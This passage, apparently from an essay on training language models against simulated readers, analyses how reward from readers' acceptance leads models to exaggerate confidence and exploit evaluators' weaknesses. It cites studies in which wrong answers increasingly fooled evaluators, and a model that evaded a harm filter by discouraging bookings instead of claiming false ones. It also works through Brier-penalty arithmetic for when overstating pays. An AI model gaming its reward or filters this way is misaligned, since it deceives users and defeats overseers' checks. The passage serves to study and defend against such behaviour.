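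**Varied readers** reduce the effect of any one reader's quirks. If only one surrogate in five trusts catalogue years, mentioning a year moves the average forecast a fifth as far as it would if they all did. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) suggests a way to make the variety more humanlike. It trains a model to play readers who update their beliefs by a formula with two weights, one for their prior belief and one for the new evidence. For a perfectly rational reader, both weights are 1. In one example, the simulated reader's weights are close to 1 and about 0.3, and the trained model imitates this reader more closely than the untrained one does in the first round.

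Training with a variety of readers can't remove a weakness that most of them share. Wen and colleagues' second reward came from the preferences of a large, mixed population of chatbot users, and the share of wrong answers that evaluators believed still rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. Variety can also backfire if the model can detect which reader it has, because it can then learn a separate way to win over each one. Williams and colleagues note that a model usually has no information about the paid annotators who judge it, so it can exploit only weaknesses that are common among them. A trainer who uses several surrogate readers should hide from the model which one will read the text.

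A developer can also **retrain the reader against the model**. After each round, the surrogate sees the model's latest texts with the right answers and learns to ignore cues that no longer predict anything. If the model mentions a catalogue year in every paragraph, the year soon stops raising the surrogate's confidence. This works well against empty flourishes, but even a perfectly trained reader can't recover information that the model leaves out. The judge in *Bayesian Persuasion* knows the prosecutor's strategy exactly and draws every correct conclusion from it, yet she still convicts 60% of defendants. So if the reward is acceptance, retraining the reader doesn't make the model informative. Jain and Perchet find something similar for a reader who drops the calibration test and instead learns from experience which actions have worked well. Against many natural ways of learning, the forecaster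 can secure at least as much as it could under the calibration test, and sometimes more.

Even when the reward is accurate belief, retraining gradually makes the surrogate better than people at interpreting this particular model's texts. It might learn that "fairly sure" now means 60%, and score texts on that basis, when the technician still takes the phrase to mean 80%. To prevent this, the retraining would have to regularly include new forecasts from people.

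Another safeguard is to filter the training data. Williams and colleagues did this with a second model that removed conversations it judged harmful. This reduced the harm in some settings, but in the booking task the model stopped claiming false successes and learned to discourage people from booking instead, which was harder for the filter to catch. Mixing in ordinary safety training was less effective. Even when it made up as much as 75% of the data, it did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. It did improve the benchmark scores, so a developer who relied on them would have thought the safeguard had worked.

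The remaining defence is **a direct proper score beside the decision reward**. The model states a probability alongside its text, and part of its reward is the Brier score of that number. How much this helps depends on the rest of the reward. Suppose the model gets 1 whenever the technician orders, right or wrong, minus k times the Brier penalty. If an answer has probability p of being right, and p is below her threshold, overstating it as 80% gets her to order but raises the expected penalty by k · (0.8 − p)². The model therefore exaggerates whenever p is above 0.8 − 1/√k.

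| Weight on the Brier penalty | The model overstates answers whose chance of being right is |
|---|---|
| 1 | anything below 80% |
| 2 | between 9% and 80% |
| 25 | between 60% and 80% |
| 100 | between 70% and 80% |

Even if a model's reward gives heavy weight to the reader's interests, the model can still gain by exaggerating when the probability is just below the threshold at which she would act. Partly aligning the rewards doesn't always make a model more informative, either. Kamenica and Gentzkow find that a sender can communicate less when its interests move closer to the reader's.

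If the other part of the reward is the technician's actual benefit, or a proper score of her forecast, it doesn't conflict with the Brier term as long as she takes numbers literally. Both parts are then highest at the honest probability, so their sum is too, whatever the weights. If she discounts the number, the two parts conflict again, because the Brier term is highest when the model states 80% and the score of her forecast is highest when it states 94%. The model then states a number in between. To keep the stated number true, a developer would have to score her forecast after she has seen information that helps her use the number, such as the model's past record. The Brier term also still needs the extra point for a right answer, to keep the model from answering wrongly on purpose.

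A score for the stated number ignores the prose around it, so the trainer also has to keep scoring the forecast the technician makes from the whole text. A wide gap between her forecast and the stated number is a useful warning. The people and surrogates who supply these forecasts become part of the training, so the developer needs to test the finished model on readers who took no part in training.
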